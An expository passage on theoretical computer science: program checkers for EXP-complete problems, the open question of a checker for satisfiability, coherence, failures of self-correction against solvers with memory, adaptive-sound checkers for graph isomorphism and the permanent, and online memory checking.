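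### From powerful oracles to checkable problems

An oracle can hold any table, but a program for π only has to answer π correctly. To build a checker, we must be able to compute the entries of the honest oracle's table from those answers.

This is possible for EXP-complete problems, the problems in EXP to which every other problem in EXP reduces in polynomial time. One example is deciding which side can force a win from a given position in chess generalised to n × n boards. The oracle can hold a full record, in multilinear form, of the run on x of an algorithm that solves the problem in exponential time. The algorithm is deterministic, so only one such record exists, and we could find any entry in exponential time by running the algorithm. Finding any bit of the record is therefore a problem in EXP, which we can reduce to the original problem. A correct program for that problem can thus supply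 every answer the verifier needs.

Babai and colleagues conclude that every EXP-complete problem has a function-restricted proof. Its complement has one too, since we can exchange YES and NO at the end of the algorithm. Every EXP-complete problem therefore has a checker, by Blum and Kannan's theorem. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve these problems, so the checker lets users test answers they can't compute quickly.

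The result also essentially answers a question that Blum and Kannan left open, whether every problem with a function-restricted proof has an ordinary interactive proof. The answer is no unless PSPACE = EXP, because an EXP-complete problem with an ordinary interactive proof would be in PSPACE, and so would every other problem in EXP. Unless PSPACE = EXP, a verifier that checks an EXP-complete problem with a single prover therefore needs the fixed-solver assumption, whatever questions it asks.

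For NEXP-complete problems the construction fails, for the same reason we couldn't extract a colouring of the huge graph. An input may have many valid certificates, and all the answers must come from the same one. Babai and colleagues know only that honest provers can do this in exponential time with an NP oracle (EXP^NP), which is enough to find the alphabetically first certificate. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) gives the example of SUCCINCT 3SAT, which asks whether an exponentially long formula with a short description is satisfiable. An arbitrary oracle can prove a YES answer, but the problem doesn't seem to have a program checker.

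There is some evidence that NEXP-complete problems have no checker. Hirahara (2015) points out in *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* that any problem with a checker must be in NEXP, and so must its complement. If a NEXP-complete problem had a checker, the complement of every problem in NEXP would therefore also be in NEXP. Nobody has ruled this out, but it would mean that NO answers to these problems have exponentially long certificates, just as YES answers do.

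### Does satisfiability have a checker?

Satisfiability is in NP and is therefore far easier than these problems, but whether it has a checker is a long-standing open question. The only missing piece is a function-restricted proof for its complement, unsatisfiability.

Either every NP-complete problem has a checker or none does. Mahmoody-Ghidary (2010), in *Studies in the Efficiency and (versus) Security of Cryptographic Tasks*, gives Richard Beigel's theorem that if two problems reduce to each other, either both have checkers or neither does. To check a program for the first problem, we translate the input into questions about the second. We then run the second problem's checker on each question, and answer the checker's queries by translating them back and running the program we are checking. A checker for three-colouring ordinary graphs would therefore give us one for satisfiability.

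In Mahmoody-Ghidary's restatement of the question, satisfiability has a checker exactly when unsatisfiability has a two-prover proof whose honest provers need only randomised polynomial time and an oracle for NP. But in the known proofs, the honest prover has to count satisfying assignments.

A positive answer would follow from a result that cryptographers have long wanted. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all cryptography needs such functions. Cryptographers would like to show that reversing some f is as hard as solving satisfiability. One way would be to find a procedure R that decides satisfiability with the help of any program that reverses f on most outputs. If someone found R, we could check a satisfiability program P on a formula x as follows:

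1. Pick many random inputs u and compute f(u) for each. The claim that some z satisfies f(z) = f(u) can be written as a formula, so use P to look for z one bit at a time.
2. Apply f to each z. Every f(u) certainly has a solution, so output BUGGY if P fails to find one too often.
3. Otherwise run R on x, using P to reverse f whenever R needs it. Output CORRECT if R and P agree on x, and BUGGY if they don't.

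A correct P always finds a valid z. A program that passes the second step almost certainly reverses f on most outputs, which is all that R requires. R therefore almost certainly decides x correctly, even if P is wrong on x. The third step assumes that P still behaves as it did during the test *(fixed solver)*. Nobody has found R, so this isn't yet a checker, but a proof that satisfiability has no checker would show that no such R exists.

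The same reasoning applies to other search problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to test. One example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mahmoody-Ghidary shows that if a randomised algorithm could decide satisfiability using solutions to such a problem, satisfiability would have a checker.

In 2010 Mahmoody-Ghidary wrote that the question had been open for more than two decades, and Hirahara still listed it as open in 2015. More recent work on certifying unsatisfiability has instead tried to keep the prover's work close to that of practical solvers. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) does this with a single prover, for a solving method based on a restricted form of resolution. Resolution combines two clauses of a formula into a new one, for instance deriving "b or c" from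 "a or b" and "not a or c". A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when repeated resolution leads to an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to arbitrary resolution proofs by using one prover and one oracle. The resolution proof may be exponentially longer than the formula, but the verifier's time grows only in proportion to the formula's length plus the logarithm of the proof's length. In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a program that reads the whole proof. The provers had an overhead of about 150 times compared with picosat, an ordinary satisfiability solver.

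This protocol doesn't settle whether satisfiability has a checker, because its oracle holds an encoded resolution proof, which a program that only decides satisfiability might not be able to supply. Czerner and colleagues also warn that a verifier can't check whether a prover is memoryless or whether two provers are independent. In their view, such protocols can provide safety but are unsuitable where security is needed.

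### Some problems have no checker

The evidence against checkers for NEXP-complete problems depends on unproved assumptions about complexity classes. For some other problems, we can prove without such assumptions that no checker exists. The proof uses a property called coherence, which Yao introduced in *Coherent functions and program checkers* (1990). A problem is *coherent* if a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can determine its answer on any input by asking for its answers on other inputs. Satisfiability is coherent because an algorithm can set a formula's first variable to true and then to false, and ask about the two simplified formulas. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of them is.

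Every problem π with a checker C is coherent. We can find π(x) without querying π at x by running C twice on x. We answer C's queries about other inputs with the true value of π, and its queries about x with YES throughout the first run and NO throughout the second. The answers in one run match a program that is correct on every input, so C almost certainly outputs CORRECT, while those in the other match a program that is wrong on x, so C almost certainly outputs BUGGY. The answer we gave for x in the run where C output CORRECT is π(x). With confidence parameter k = 20, the method fails with probability at most about two in a million.

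An *incoherent* problem therefore has no checker, and in a sense almost every problem is incoherent. Suppose we choose the right answer for each input, YES or NO, by tossing a coin. The answers on other inputs then contain no information about the answer on x, so any given algorithm succeeds on x with probability at most 1/2. It succeeds on m inputs that are far enough apart in length with probability at most 1/2^m, so it succeeds on all inputs with probability zero. Since there are only countably many algorithms, with probability 1 none of them succeeds on all inputs, and the problem is incoherent.

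We can construct an incoherent problem that an algorithm can solve, unlike a problem made up of infinitely many coin tosses. We list all the randomised polynomial-time algorithms that might show the problem to be coherent. For each one in turn, we pick an input x too long for any earlier algorithm to have queried in its own test. We work out what the current algorithm would most probably answer on x and make the opposite answer correct. Every input we never pick gets the answer NO. Each algorithm then fails on at least one input.

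Beigel and Feigenbaum (1992), in *On being incoherent without being very hard*, continued the study of such problems and cited a related idea, autoreducibility, which Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1970. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Laplante (1998), in *On coherence, random-self-reducibility, and self-correction*, showed that for some problems, an algorithm can establish coherence if it chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, but not if it must list all its questions in advance.

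Coherence alone probably isn't enough to guarantee a checker. Hirahara studies a weaker tool called a selector, which receives two oracles for a problem, at least one of them correct on every input, and computes the right answer on x. He proves that every EXP^NP-complete problem has a selector. Such a problem is coherent because we can give the selector two copies of the correct table, with the entry for x set to YES in one and NO in the other. One copy is entirely correct, so the selector finds the answer on x. Yet these problems have no checkers unless EXP^NP = NEXP. In the coherence test, each table has at most one error, and we know where it would be. A checker must also handle a table that is wrong on x and on any number of other inputs, chosen to hide the error.

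## Why does self-correction fail when the solver remembers or changes?

A checker can reject a faulty program, but a self-corrector has to get right answers out of it. The corrector asks a set of random questions because a program that rarely errs will probably answer most of them correctly. This argument assumes that the program is always wrong on the same questions, so it fails for a solver whose errors can depend on the questions it has already received.

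Linear functions are the simplest case. A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all inputs x and y. The inputs and the outputs must each form a finite group, which is roughly a finite set where we can add or subtract any two elements and stay inside the set. For example, f(x) = 3x is linear on the whole numbers from 0 to 100 if results wrap around at 101. That function is too easy to need a corrector, but a^b modulo a prime is also linear in the exponent b, if "adding" two outputs means multiplying them.

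Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, showed how to correct such functions. To find f(x) with the help of a program P, the corrector does the following:

1. Pick an input r at random.
2. Run P on r and then on x + r.
3. Record P(x + r) − P(r) as one vote for the value of f(x).
4. Repeat with a fresh r each time, for k trials in all, and output the value with the most votes.

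If x = 5 and r = 40 in the example, a correct program returns 19 for 40 and 34 for 45, and the vote is 34 − 19 = 15, which is f(5).

### The guarantee for a fixed program

Let B be the set of inputs on which P is wrong, and let e be the fraction of inputs in B. Since r is uniformly random, it falls in B with probability e. The input x + r is uniformly random too, because it equals any given input a for exactly one r, namely a − x. So x + r also falls in B with probability e. If neither r nor x + r falls in B, the vote is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x) because f is linear. Each vote can therefore be wrong only if at least one of the two falls in B, which happens with probability at most 2e.

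This proof assumes a *fixed solver*, meaning that the set B exists before the corrector draws r. Suppose P is wrong only on the input 45, which is about 1% of the 101 inputs. When the user wants f(5), r = 40 and r = 45 give a wrong vote, and the other 99 values give the right answer. When the user wants f(45), the bad values are 0 and 45, so the corrector still succeeds even though P is always wrong on that input. But if someone can choose the program after seeing r, then for any r they can choose one that is wrong only on x + r, which makes the vote wrong. That program has the same 1% error rate, so a low error rate does not protect the corrector if the errors can depend on r.

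The votes are also independent, because each uses a fresh r and the set B stays the same *(fixed solver)*. With e = 1% and k = 11, each vote is wrong with probability at most 0.02, and the majority is wrong only if at least six votes are. There are 462 ways to choose six votes out of eleven, so the probability of exactly six wrong votes is at most 462 × 0.02⁶ × 0.98⁵. Adding the much smaller terms for seven or more gives at most about 2.7 in 100 million.

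If e is below 1/4, each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, so the majority is reliable given enough trials. The corrector needs more trials as e approaches 1/4. The MIT lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* assume an error rate of at most 1/8, while Warmbrand allows 1/5 in a similar corrector for remainders.

### The same error rate from a solver that keeps count

When k = 11, each request to the corrector takes 22 questions, so a solver that errs on 1% of all questions averages 0.22 wrong answers per request. A fixed program's errors are scattered over the requests at random, but a solver that keeps count can answer correctly for many requests and then make its errors together.

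In most requests, this solver answers everything correctly. In the rest, it picks six of the eleven trials and adds the same offset d to its answer to the second question in each. Six votes then go to f(x) + d and five to f(x), so the corrector outputs the wrong value. Corrupting a request takes six wrong answers out of 22, so a solver with a 1% error rate can corrupt 0.01 × 22/6, or 3.7%, of all requests. That is more than a million times the failure rate with a fixed program. No solver with this error rate can corrupt more, because a wrong majority needs six wrong votes and each wrong vote needs at least one wrong answer.

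Checking the solver's error rate one question at a time wouldn't reveal the difference. The solver can choose at random which requests and trials to corrupt, and half the time it can subtract d from its first answer instead of adding d to its second, which changes the vote in the same way. The probability of being wrong is then exactly 1% for each of the 22 answers and 2% for each vote. The bound of 2e still holds on average, but the votes are no longer independent, because the wrong ones occur in groups of six.

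More trials make this worse, whereas for a fixed program every extra pair of trials makes failure less likely. With k trials, for odd k, the solver has to spoil (k + 1)/2 of the 2k answers to corrupt a request, so it can corrupt a fraction 0.04 × k/(k + 1) of requests. That is 2% for one trial, 3.7% for eleven, and nearly 4% for about a hundred.

Errors can also be correlated by accident. *Interactive Proofs with Space Bounded Provers* (Kilian and Rubinfeld, 1992) mentions hardware faults that evolve over time, and software in which certain inputs have unintended side effects on later runs. Suppose a processor overheats for 1% of the time, in long stretches, and returns garbage until it cools. Requests made during such a stretch get eleven garbage votes, so about 1% of requests fail, which is still several hundred thousand times the rate for a fixed program. The user would probably notice,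 because garbage votes rarely agree. But if the answers are single bits, one value always gets at least six of the eleven votes, and during overheating that value is wrong half the time.

### Passing the test and failing afterwards

The user knows that e is small only because the program has passed a self-tester. Warmbrand's tester for modular multiplication takes about 29,000 runs of the program. A solver that answers its first 30,000 questions correctly and all later ones wrongly is certain to pass, and it needs only a 15-bit counter.

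The tester estimates the solver's error rate from a random sample of its answers. If the solver is fixed, all its answers come from a single table, so the sample is evidence about the entries the tester didn't look up. If the solver changes after the test, the estimate is still accurate for the sampled answers, but later answers come from a different table that the tester never sampled, and their error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

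Periodic retesting doesn't help if the solver can recognise a test. The standard test for linear functions picks random x and y and compares P(x) + P(y) with P(x + y), so the third question in each round is the sum of the first two. A solver that remembers its questions can answer correctly by default and add offsets only when it sees the pattern of a correction request.

The solver may not need to pass the test on every pair of inputs. According to MIT's notes, if a function P fails this test on a fraction δ of random pairs x and y, and δ is below 1/16, then some linear function agrees with P on all but at most a 2δ fraction of inputs. The proof constructs that linear function by a vote: its value at x is the most common value of P(x + y) − P(y) over every y in the group. The vote uses P's answers to questions that nobody asked, so the proof needs a fixed solver, one that has a definite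 answer to each of them.

The theorem can fail for functions that output a single bit if the solver keeps count of its questions. Let the inputs be strings of bits, and let f(x) indicate whether some chosen positions of x contain an odd number of 1s. This function is linear if we add bits so that 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the solver counts questions in a repeating cycle of three, answering the first correctly and giving the wrong bit for the second and third. Every round of the test consists of three consecutive questions, so it contains exactly two wrong answers, wherever in the cycle it begins. The two errors cancel, so the solver passes every round even though two thirds of its answers are wrong.

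The corrector computes each vote from a pair of consecutive answers, and the flips cancel in only one pair out of three. At least seven of the eleven votes are therefore wrong, so the corrector outputs the wrong bit on every request. Warmbrand's testers include a second test that compares answers in pairs. It would expose this solver but not the one that waits for 30,000 questions.

### What the questions reveal together

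The solvers described so far only need to keep count. A solver that remembers the questions themselves can also work out which input the user cares about.

In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow define a random self-reduction by requiring that the distribution of each question depend only on the length of x. The definition does not limit what several questions reveal together. Each of the linear corrector's 22 questions is uniformly random, so one question alone reveals nothing about x, but a solver that sees both 40 and 45 can subtract one from the other and find that x is 5.

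The solver can find the input x from all 22 questions, even if it doesn't know which ones belong together. The questions form 231 pairs, and in eleven of these the two questions differ by x. If the group is large, any other difference almost certainly turns up at most twice. If the solver doesn't know the order of the questions, however, it can't distinguish x from −x.

When the questions come in their usual order, the solver can compute x after receiving the second one and before answering it. It can therefore answer correctly on every request except those for one chosen input, and make the corrector fail on that input every time. If at most 3.6% of requests are for that input, the overall error rate stays below 1%. If one request in a million is for it, the solver gives six wrong answers in 22 million, which a user would be unlikely to find by spot checks.

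The most valuable part of the self-correction guarantee is that, for a fixed program, the corrector works on every input, with a probability of failure that depends only on the corrector's random choices. A solver with memory removes this protection, because a low overall error rate then limits only the average number of failures, and the solver determines which users they affect.

The same leak occurs in the corrector for polynomials. To find a polynomial's value at x, the corrector picks a random direction r, queries the solver at x + r, x + 2r and so on, and fits a curve through the answers to recover the value at x. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 such points. Babai and colleagues use this method to correct programs for EXP-complete problems. Each point is random on its own, but a solver can compute x from any two of them and their places in the sequence. For example, 2(x + r) −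 (x + 2r) = x.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow also describe a stronger property, in which any t questions taken together reveal only the length of the input. For a linear function f, we can achieve this by splitting x into t + 1 random parts that add up to x, asking for the value of f at each part, and adding the answers. Any t of the parts are independent and uniformly random. However, a vote can now be wrong with probability up to (t + 1)e. And since all t + 1 parts add up to x, the method hides x only if no single solver sees all of them.

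For harder functions, hiding the input from a single solver may be impossible. Feigenbaum and Fortnow report an earlier result by Martín Abadi, Feigenbaum and Joe Kilian that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no NP-hard function (one at least as hard as every problem in NP) can be computed with one solver's help while revealing only the input's length. The hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes built on NP, each containing the one before. It collapses if the classes stop growing at some point, which most complexity theorists believe doesn't happen.

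Random self-reductions that choose later questions based on earlier answers have a further weakness. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's definition requires each question to hide x only if the answers so far were correct. After a wrong answer, the next question may depend on x in a way that even a solver without memory could detect.

### Random answers without memory

A solver does not behave as a fixed function if it answers at random, changes with time or position, adapts to earlier questions, or shares what it learns with other copies of itself. Random answers are the mildest of these departures, and they do no harm if the solver has no memory.

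For the linear corrector, this is easy to prove. Suppose the solver draws each answer from a distribution that depends only on the question, and let e be the probability that it answers a random question incorrectly. Each vote uses a fresh r and two fresh answers, so the votes are independent and each is wrong with probability at most 2e. With e = 1% and k = 11, the failure probability is again at most 2.7 in 100 million.

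Interactive proofs and checkers need more care because they may ask the same question twice. For example, the verifier built from a checker C asks the prover about x before running C. Suppose the right answer is NO, and the prover answers every other question correctly but tosses a coin each time it is asked about x. If C asks about x once, then with probability 1/4 the prover answers YES to the verifier and NO to C. The verifier then almost certainly accepts a false claim, as it did when a prover with memory changed its answer on purpose. Raising the confidence parameter k doesn't help.

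Storing the answers, as described earlier, prevents this. To prove that it is enough, compare two ways of running a verifier V on an input x:

- V questions the memoryless solver and stores the answers.
- Before V tosses any coins, the solver draws one answer to every question that V could possibly ask and writes them all in a table F. V then takes its answers from F.

V runs in polynomial time, so its questions have a limited length and the table is finite. Any given sequence of questions and answers has the same probability in both cases. At each step, V's next question depends only on its coins and the answers it has received. If the question is new, its answer comes from the same distribution in both cases and is independent of the conversation so far. If the question is a repeat, V gets the old answer in both cases.

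In the second case, F is a fixed function before V tosses its first coin, so if the claim is false, V accepts with probability at most 1/2^k, whichever table the solver drew. Averaging over the tables gives the same bound for the second case, and hence for the first.

The proof requires the solver's answer to each new question to be independent of the conversation so far, and a solver with memory can violate this requirement. The solver doesn't have to be deterministic. For soundness, a memoryless random solver therefore satisfies the fixed-solver assumption, provided that the verifier stores the answers to repeated questions.

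Storing answers is safer than repeating a question and rejecting if the answers differ. Kilian and Rubinfeld use repeated questions to catch provers with limited memory, but they point out that an honest prover that answers at random might contradict itself and fail.

### Answers that change with time or position

A deterministic solver can defeat the corrector with one bit of memory. Suppose it alternates between answering with f and with f + d, starting with f, for some nonzero offset d. It keeps no record of the questions and has no information about x. In every trial, the vote is f(x + r) + d − f(r), which equals f(x) + d, so all eleven votes agree on the same wrong value.

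Kilian and Rubinfeld describe a solver with s bits of memory as 2^s fixed functions and a rule for moving from one to another after each question. The alternating solver has two functions, f and f + d. The corrector would work with either one alone. Although f + d is wrong on every input, the two offsets in each vote would cancel. The corrector fails with the alternating solver because each vote combines one answer from each function.

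The alternating solver is wrong half the time, so a tester that sampled it would normally notice. But a solver whose errors depend only on position can keep its error rate below 1%. It can add the offset to six answers in the last of every 28 requests (616 questions), which gives an error rate of 0.97% and takes ten bits of memory.

These solvers rely on each question coming in a predictable position, so the user might defend against them by shuffling the questions. How well this works depends on how widely the user shuffles. If the user shuffles only within each trial, tossing a coin to decide whether to ask about r or x + r first, then the alternating solver makes each vote either f(x) + d or f(x) − d, and the right value gets no votes.

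Shuffling all 22 questions of a request works better. A vote is right if both of its questions are in odd positions or both are in even positions, which happens with probability 10/21. The right value gets a majority of the votes in about 56% of requests. Shuffling can't do much more here, because half of the solver's answers are still wrong.

The solver with the 1% error rate is a better test of shuffling. If the user shuffles each request separately, the solver's six errors still fall in the same request, but for functions with one-bit answers they fall in six different trials with a probability of only 40%. The solver therefore corrupts about 1.5% of requests instead of 3.7%, which is still far more than a fixed program would corrupt.

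The user can guard against such solvers by pooling the questions from many requests and shuffling the whole pool. Suppose the solver errs at 1% of the positions. For any six questions in a request, the probability that all six land on bad positions is at most 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. The majority can be wrong only if at least six trials each include a question at a bad position, and there are 462 × 2⁶ = 29,568 ways to choose six trials and one question from each. The corrector therefore fails on a given request with probability at most 3 in 100 million, almost the same as for a fixed program.

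The solver may use a different table of answers, with different errors, at every position in the pool, as long as the average error rate is 1%. But it must fix the whole sequence of tables before the user shuffles, and it can't switch tables in response to the questions it sees.

### Answers that depend on earlier questions

An adaptive solver can work out which questions belong together by comparing them, even if they arrive in an unknown order. Suppose the user shuffles all 22 questions of a request and sends them one by one. The solver records each question and looks for differences that recur. Two complete pairs, r₁, x + r₁, r₂ and x + r₂, aren't enough to identify x, because the differences x and r₁ − r₂ both repeat. When the third pair is complete, one difference has occurred three times, and in a large group that difference is almost certainly x or −x.

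The solver recognises this when the last question of the third pair arrives, so it can still corrupt that pair and the eight completed later, and it needs only six. It doesn't need to know whether the difference is x or −x. Within each pair, it can treat one question as the other plus the difference and make the offset always favour the same side. The six votes are then either all too high by d or all too low by d, so they form a majority for one wrong value. Shuffling within a request therefore doesn't reduce the 3.7%.

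Pooling requests only gives the solver more questions to compare. A pool of 1,000 requests contains 22,000 questions, which form about 242 million pairs. An ordinary computer can quickly search these pairs for repeated differences.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld studied the problem of adaptive programs in *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (1989), before their work on self-correction appeared. Kilian and Rubinfeld report that Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues found a way to correct some polynomials with programs that have limited memory, in *Self-Testing/Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (1991).

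### Copies that share what they have seen

The user could also run two copies of the solver, sending every r to one and every x + r to the other. Each copy then receives eleven independent, uniformly random questions. Neither list on its own contains any information about x, so if the copies can't communicate, they can't single out one input for wrong answers, even if they remember every question.

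The copies can still corrupt requests blindly, without exchanging any messages. The second copy can count its questions and, in 3.7% of requests, add d to six of its eleven answers, which again makes the overall error rate 1%. To prevent this, the user must also stop each copy from carrying anything over from one question to the next, or compare the copies' answers in a way that catches the changes. As we saw with oracle machines, a suitable verifier can establish as much with separated provers as with a fixed function. Kilian and Rubinfeld note that the same is true of a single prover whose memory is wiped after every question.

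If the copies can communicate, even just through a shared cache of recent questions, the user also loses the secrecy of x. The second copy can look up the r just sent to the first copy, subtract it from its own question, and find x before it answers.

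## Which checks still work against an adaptive solver?

The linear corrector fails against a solver with memory because it relies on answers it cannot test. Freivalds' matrix check avoids this problem because it makes no queries after it receives the product. Some checkers make further queries and still catch a wrong answer, however the solver computes its replies.

To define them, let a solver be any strategy that chooses each answer from the current question, everything the solver has seen so far, and random bits of its own. The checker asks about x, records the answer a, and may then ask more. It is *adaptive-sound* for a problem π if two conditions hold for every input x and every confidence parameter k:

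- Completeness: if the solver answers every question correctly, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
- Adaptive soundness: whatever strategy the solver follows, the probability that a is wrong and the checker still outputs CORRECT is at most 1/2^k.

Only the second condition goes beyond Blum's definition. The verdict applies to the recorded answer, so a solver gains nothing by answering x differently if asked again.

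Kilian and Rubinfeld call checkers that don't assume a fixed function "adaptive checkers", and they cite the paper on adaptive programs by Blum and colleagues for the idea. That paper appeared in *Distributed Computing And Cryptography* (Feigenbaum and Merritt, 1991), the proceedings of an October 1989 workshop in Princeton.

The definition also covers a solver that has already answered a million questions and seen every verdict, because continuing from that state is itself a strategy. A user can therefore check each answer as it arrives. With k = 40 and a million answers, the probability that any wrong answer passes is at most 10⁶/2⁴⁰, or about one in a million. The solver that answers 30,000 questions correctly and then starts to err gets no benefit from its record, because the checker never relies on it.

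An adaptive solver can still make itself useless by answering x correctly and then giving wrong answers to the later questions, so that the checker outputs BUGGY. The definition protects the user from accepting wrong answers but doesn't guarantee right ones. Self-correctors have no equivalent guarantee because they must recover the right answer from the solver's replies, which they can't do if every reply may be wrong.

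### Graph isomorphism

The checker for graph isomorphism is adaptive-sound without modification. After a YES, the checker searches for a renaming of the points that turns one graph into the other. A solver that remembers every question can influence this search, but it can't make the checker find a renaming that doesn't exist, so a wrong YES never passes.

After a NO, the solver has to match the hidden coin behind each shuffled graph H. Suppose the NO is wrong, so that some renaming σ turns G₁ into G₂. Applying σ first converts any renaming that turns G₂ into H into one that turns G₁ into H, and this step is reversible. Equally many renamings therefore turn each graph into H. With the two three-point paths from the earlier example, H is a path whose middle point is 1, 2 or 3, and each of these results from two of the six possible shuffles of either graph.

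After seeing H, the solver can guess the coin with probability exactly 1/2. Remembering earlier rounds doesn't help, because each round uses a new coin and a new shuffle that are independent of everything before. This would be true even if the checker announced every earlier coin, so the solver passes all k rounds with probability 1/2^k.

This proof requires fresh randomness. If the checker reused shuffled graphs from an earlier run, a solver that had learned which replies passed could repeat them. A checker facing a solver with memory must also keep its coin flips secret and hide indirect signs of them, such as a longer delay when it shuffles one of the graphs.

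### The permanent and PSPACE-complete problems

The hidden coin works for graph isomorphism because of a symmetry that most problems lack. Checkers for harder problems use polynomials instead.

The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of products. Each product takes one entry from every row and every column, and the sum runs over all the ways to do this. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. It looks like the determinant without the minus signs, but the best known general methods for computing it take exponential time. Babai and colleagues note that the first interactive proofs for such problems imply a checker for the permanent. One version works as follows, for a solver that supposedly computes permanents modulo a large prime p:

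1. Ask for the permanent of the matrix A and record the answer. Then ask for the permanents of the n smaller matrices that result from deleting the first row and one column of A. Multiply each by the first-row entry of its deleted column and add up the results. Output BUGGY if the total differs from the recorded answer.
2. Take two of the smaller matrices, M and N, and form D(t) = (1 − t)M + tN, which equals M at t = 0 and N at t = 1. The permanent of D(t) is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1. Ask for its values at t = 2, 3, …, n − 1. Together with the recorded values for M and N, these determine a single polynomial g.
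3. Pick t at random from 0 to p − 1, and record g(t) as the solver's claim about the permanent of D(t). This one claim replaces the claims about M and N. Merge it with the claim about the next matrix in the same way, until only one claim is left.
4. Treat the last matrix as the new A and its claim as the recorded answer, and start again. When the matrix is small enough, compute its permanent directly and compare.

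For example, let A have rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and let p = 101. The third matrix in step 1 is multiplied by 0, so we can ignore it. The first has rows (2, 3) and (5, 6) and permanent 27, and the second has rows (1, 3) and (4, 6) and permanent 18. The permanent of A is therefore 27 + 18 = 45.

Suppose the solver returns 46. To make the total match, it must give a wrong value for at least one of the smaller matrices, and it returns 28 and 18. The two matrices share a column, so the polynomial is a straight line, which two values determine. The true line is 27 − 9t, but the solver's answers give 28 − 10t. If the checker picks t = 7, the solver is committed to −42. The checker computes the permanent of D(7) itself, gets −36, and outputs BUGGY. The two lines meet only at t = 1, so the error goes undetected with probability 1/101.

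The same thing happens in larger matrices. If either of two merged claims is wrong, then g differs from the true polynomial, whatever the solver answers at t = 2, 3 and so on. Two different polynomials of degree at most n − 1 agree at no more than n − 1 values of t, and the checker draws t only after it has all the answers that determine g. It then computes the next claim itself, without asking for the permanent of D(t), so the solver cannot revise that claim. There are fewer than n²/2 merges, so a wrong answer passes with probability below n³/(2p). For n = 100 and a prime p above a trillion, that is less than one in two million, and the checker asks about 330,000 questions.

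This argument holds even if the solver invents each answer instead of reading them all from the same table, as long as the solver gives each answer before the checker picks the next random number.

For PSPACE-complete problems, the checker uses the sum-check protocol, which has the same order of events. The solver now answers only YES or NO, but the protocol requires whole polynomials. Computing each bit of a coefficient takes polynomial memory, so the checker can translate "is this bit 1?" into an instance of the problem. It collects all the bits of one polynomial, draws its random number, and moves on to the next. In the last step, it evaluates an explicit formula without the solver. A wrong NO is no harder to catch than a wrong YES because the complement of a PSPACE-complete problem is also in PSPACE.

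### Adaptive-sound checkers can't go beyond PSPACE

All these checkers come from proofs that are sound against ordinary provers, and such proofs are necessary. A problem π has an adaptive-sound checker exactly when π and its complement both have competitive proofs. Bellare and Goldwasser call an interactive proof competitive if its honest prover runs in polynomial time when given answers to instances of π.

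Both directions reuse the constructions from Blum and Kannan's theorem. In the step from proofs to a checker, the only change is that the proofs are now sound whatever the solver remembers, so the argument no longer uses the fixed-solver assumption.

For the other direction, let C be an adaptive-sound checker for π. The verifier asks the prover about x and rejects if the answer is NO. Otherwise it records the YES, runs C from there with the prover as the solver, and accepts if C outputs CORRECT. If the true answer is YES, a prover that only decides π makes the verifier accept with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. If the true answer is NO, the prover must give a wrong YES to avoid immediate rejection, and C then outputs CORRECT with probability at most 1/2^k. Swapping YES and NO in this argument gives a proof for the complement too.

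Every problem with an adaptive-sound checker has an ordinary interactive proof and therefore lies in PSPACE. Unless EXP = PSPACE, no EXP-complete problem has such a checker, although Babai and colleagues showed that all EXP-complete problems have checkers for fixed solvers. If the two classes are equal, every EXP-complete problem is also PSPACE-complete and has an adaptive-sound checker.

The checkers for EXP-complete problems break at the last step of the sum-check protocol, where the verifier has to ask for a value instead of computing it. In the earlier example, an adaptive solver would answer 42 at that step. More rounds or cleverer questions won't fix this, because the limit applies to every polynomial-time checker.

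The limit assumes that only the rules of the conversation restrict the solver. It no longer applies if, for example, the solver's memory or computing power is bounded. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) explores proofs that only have to be convincing against a cheat with limited computing power. If a special type of such proof exists, NP-complete problems become checkable in a broadened sense of Blum's definition. Whether they have checkers in the original sense is still open. An adaptive-sound checker for satisfiability would settle the question, since every adaptive-sound checker is also an ordinary one.

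### Checking a device that is supposed to remember

A storage device needs memory to answer correctly. The right answer to "what is in entry 7?" depends on what the user last stored there, so a device that answered as a fixed function would be broken. The fixed-solver assumption is therefore useless for checking storage devices, even as an approximation.

Blum, Evans, Gemmell, Kannan and Naor introduced the problem of checking such devices in 1991. *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking*, by Naor and Rothblum, studies a version in which a user stores and retrieves the bits of an n-bit file through a checker. The file is kept in a large public memory that may be faulty or hostile, and the checker has a small reliable memory. An adversary chooses both the user's requests and the public memory's replies. The adversary sees every address and value that the checker reads or writes in public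 memory, but not the checker's coin flips or the contents of its reliable memory. If the public memory behaves correctly, the checker must answer each request correctly with probability at least 0.95. If the public memory misbehaves, the checker may output BUGGY or recover the right answer, but the probability that it gives a wrong answer must be at most 0.05.

The checker needs some memory of its own to detect when an adversary restores old data. An adversary can copy the entire public memory on Monday, let the user change the file on Tuesday, and put Monday's copy back on Wednesday. Any codes or signatures that the checker added are copied too, so they still match the old file. A checker that kept nothing between requests couldn't tell that the file had changed since Monday, so it would accept the old version.

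How much memory the checker needs depends on when it must report an error. An *offline* checker may wait until the end of a long series of requests to report whether all the replies were right. An *online* checker must detect a wrong reply before passing the value to the user.

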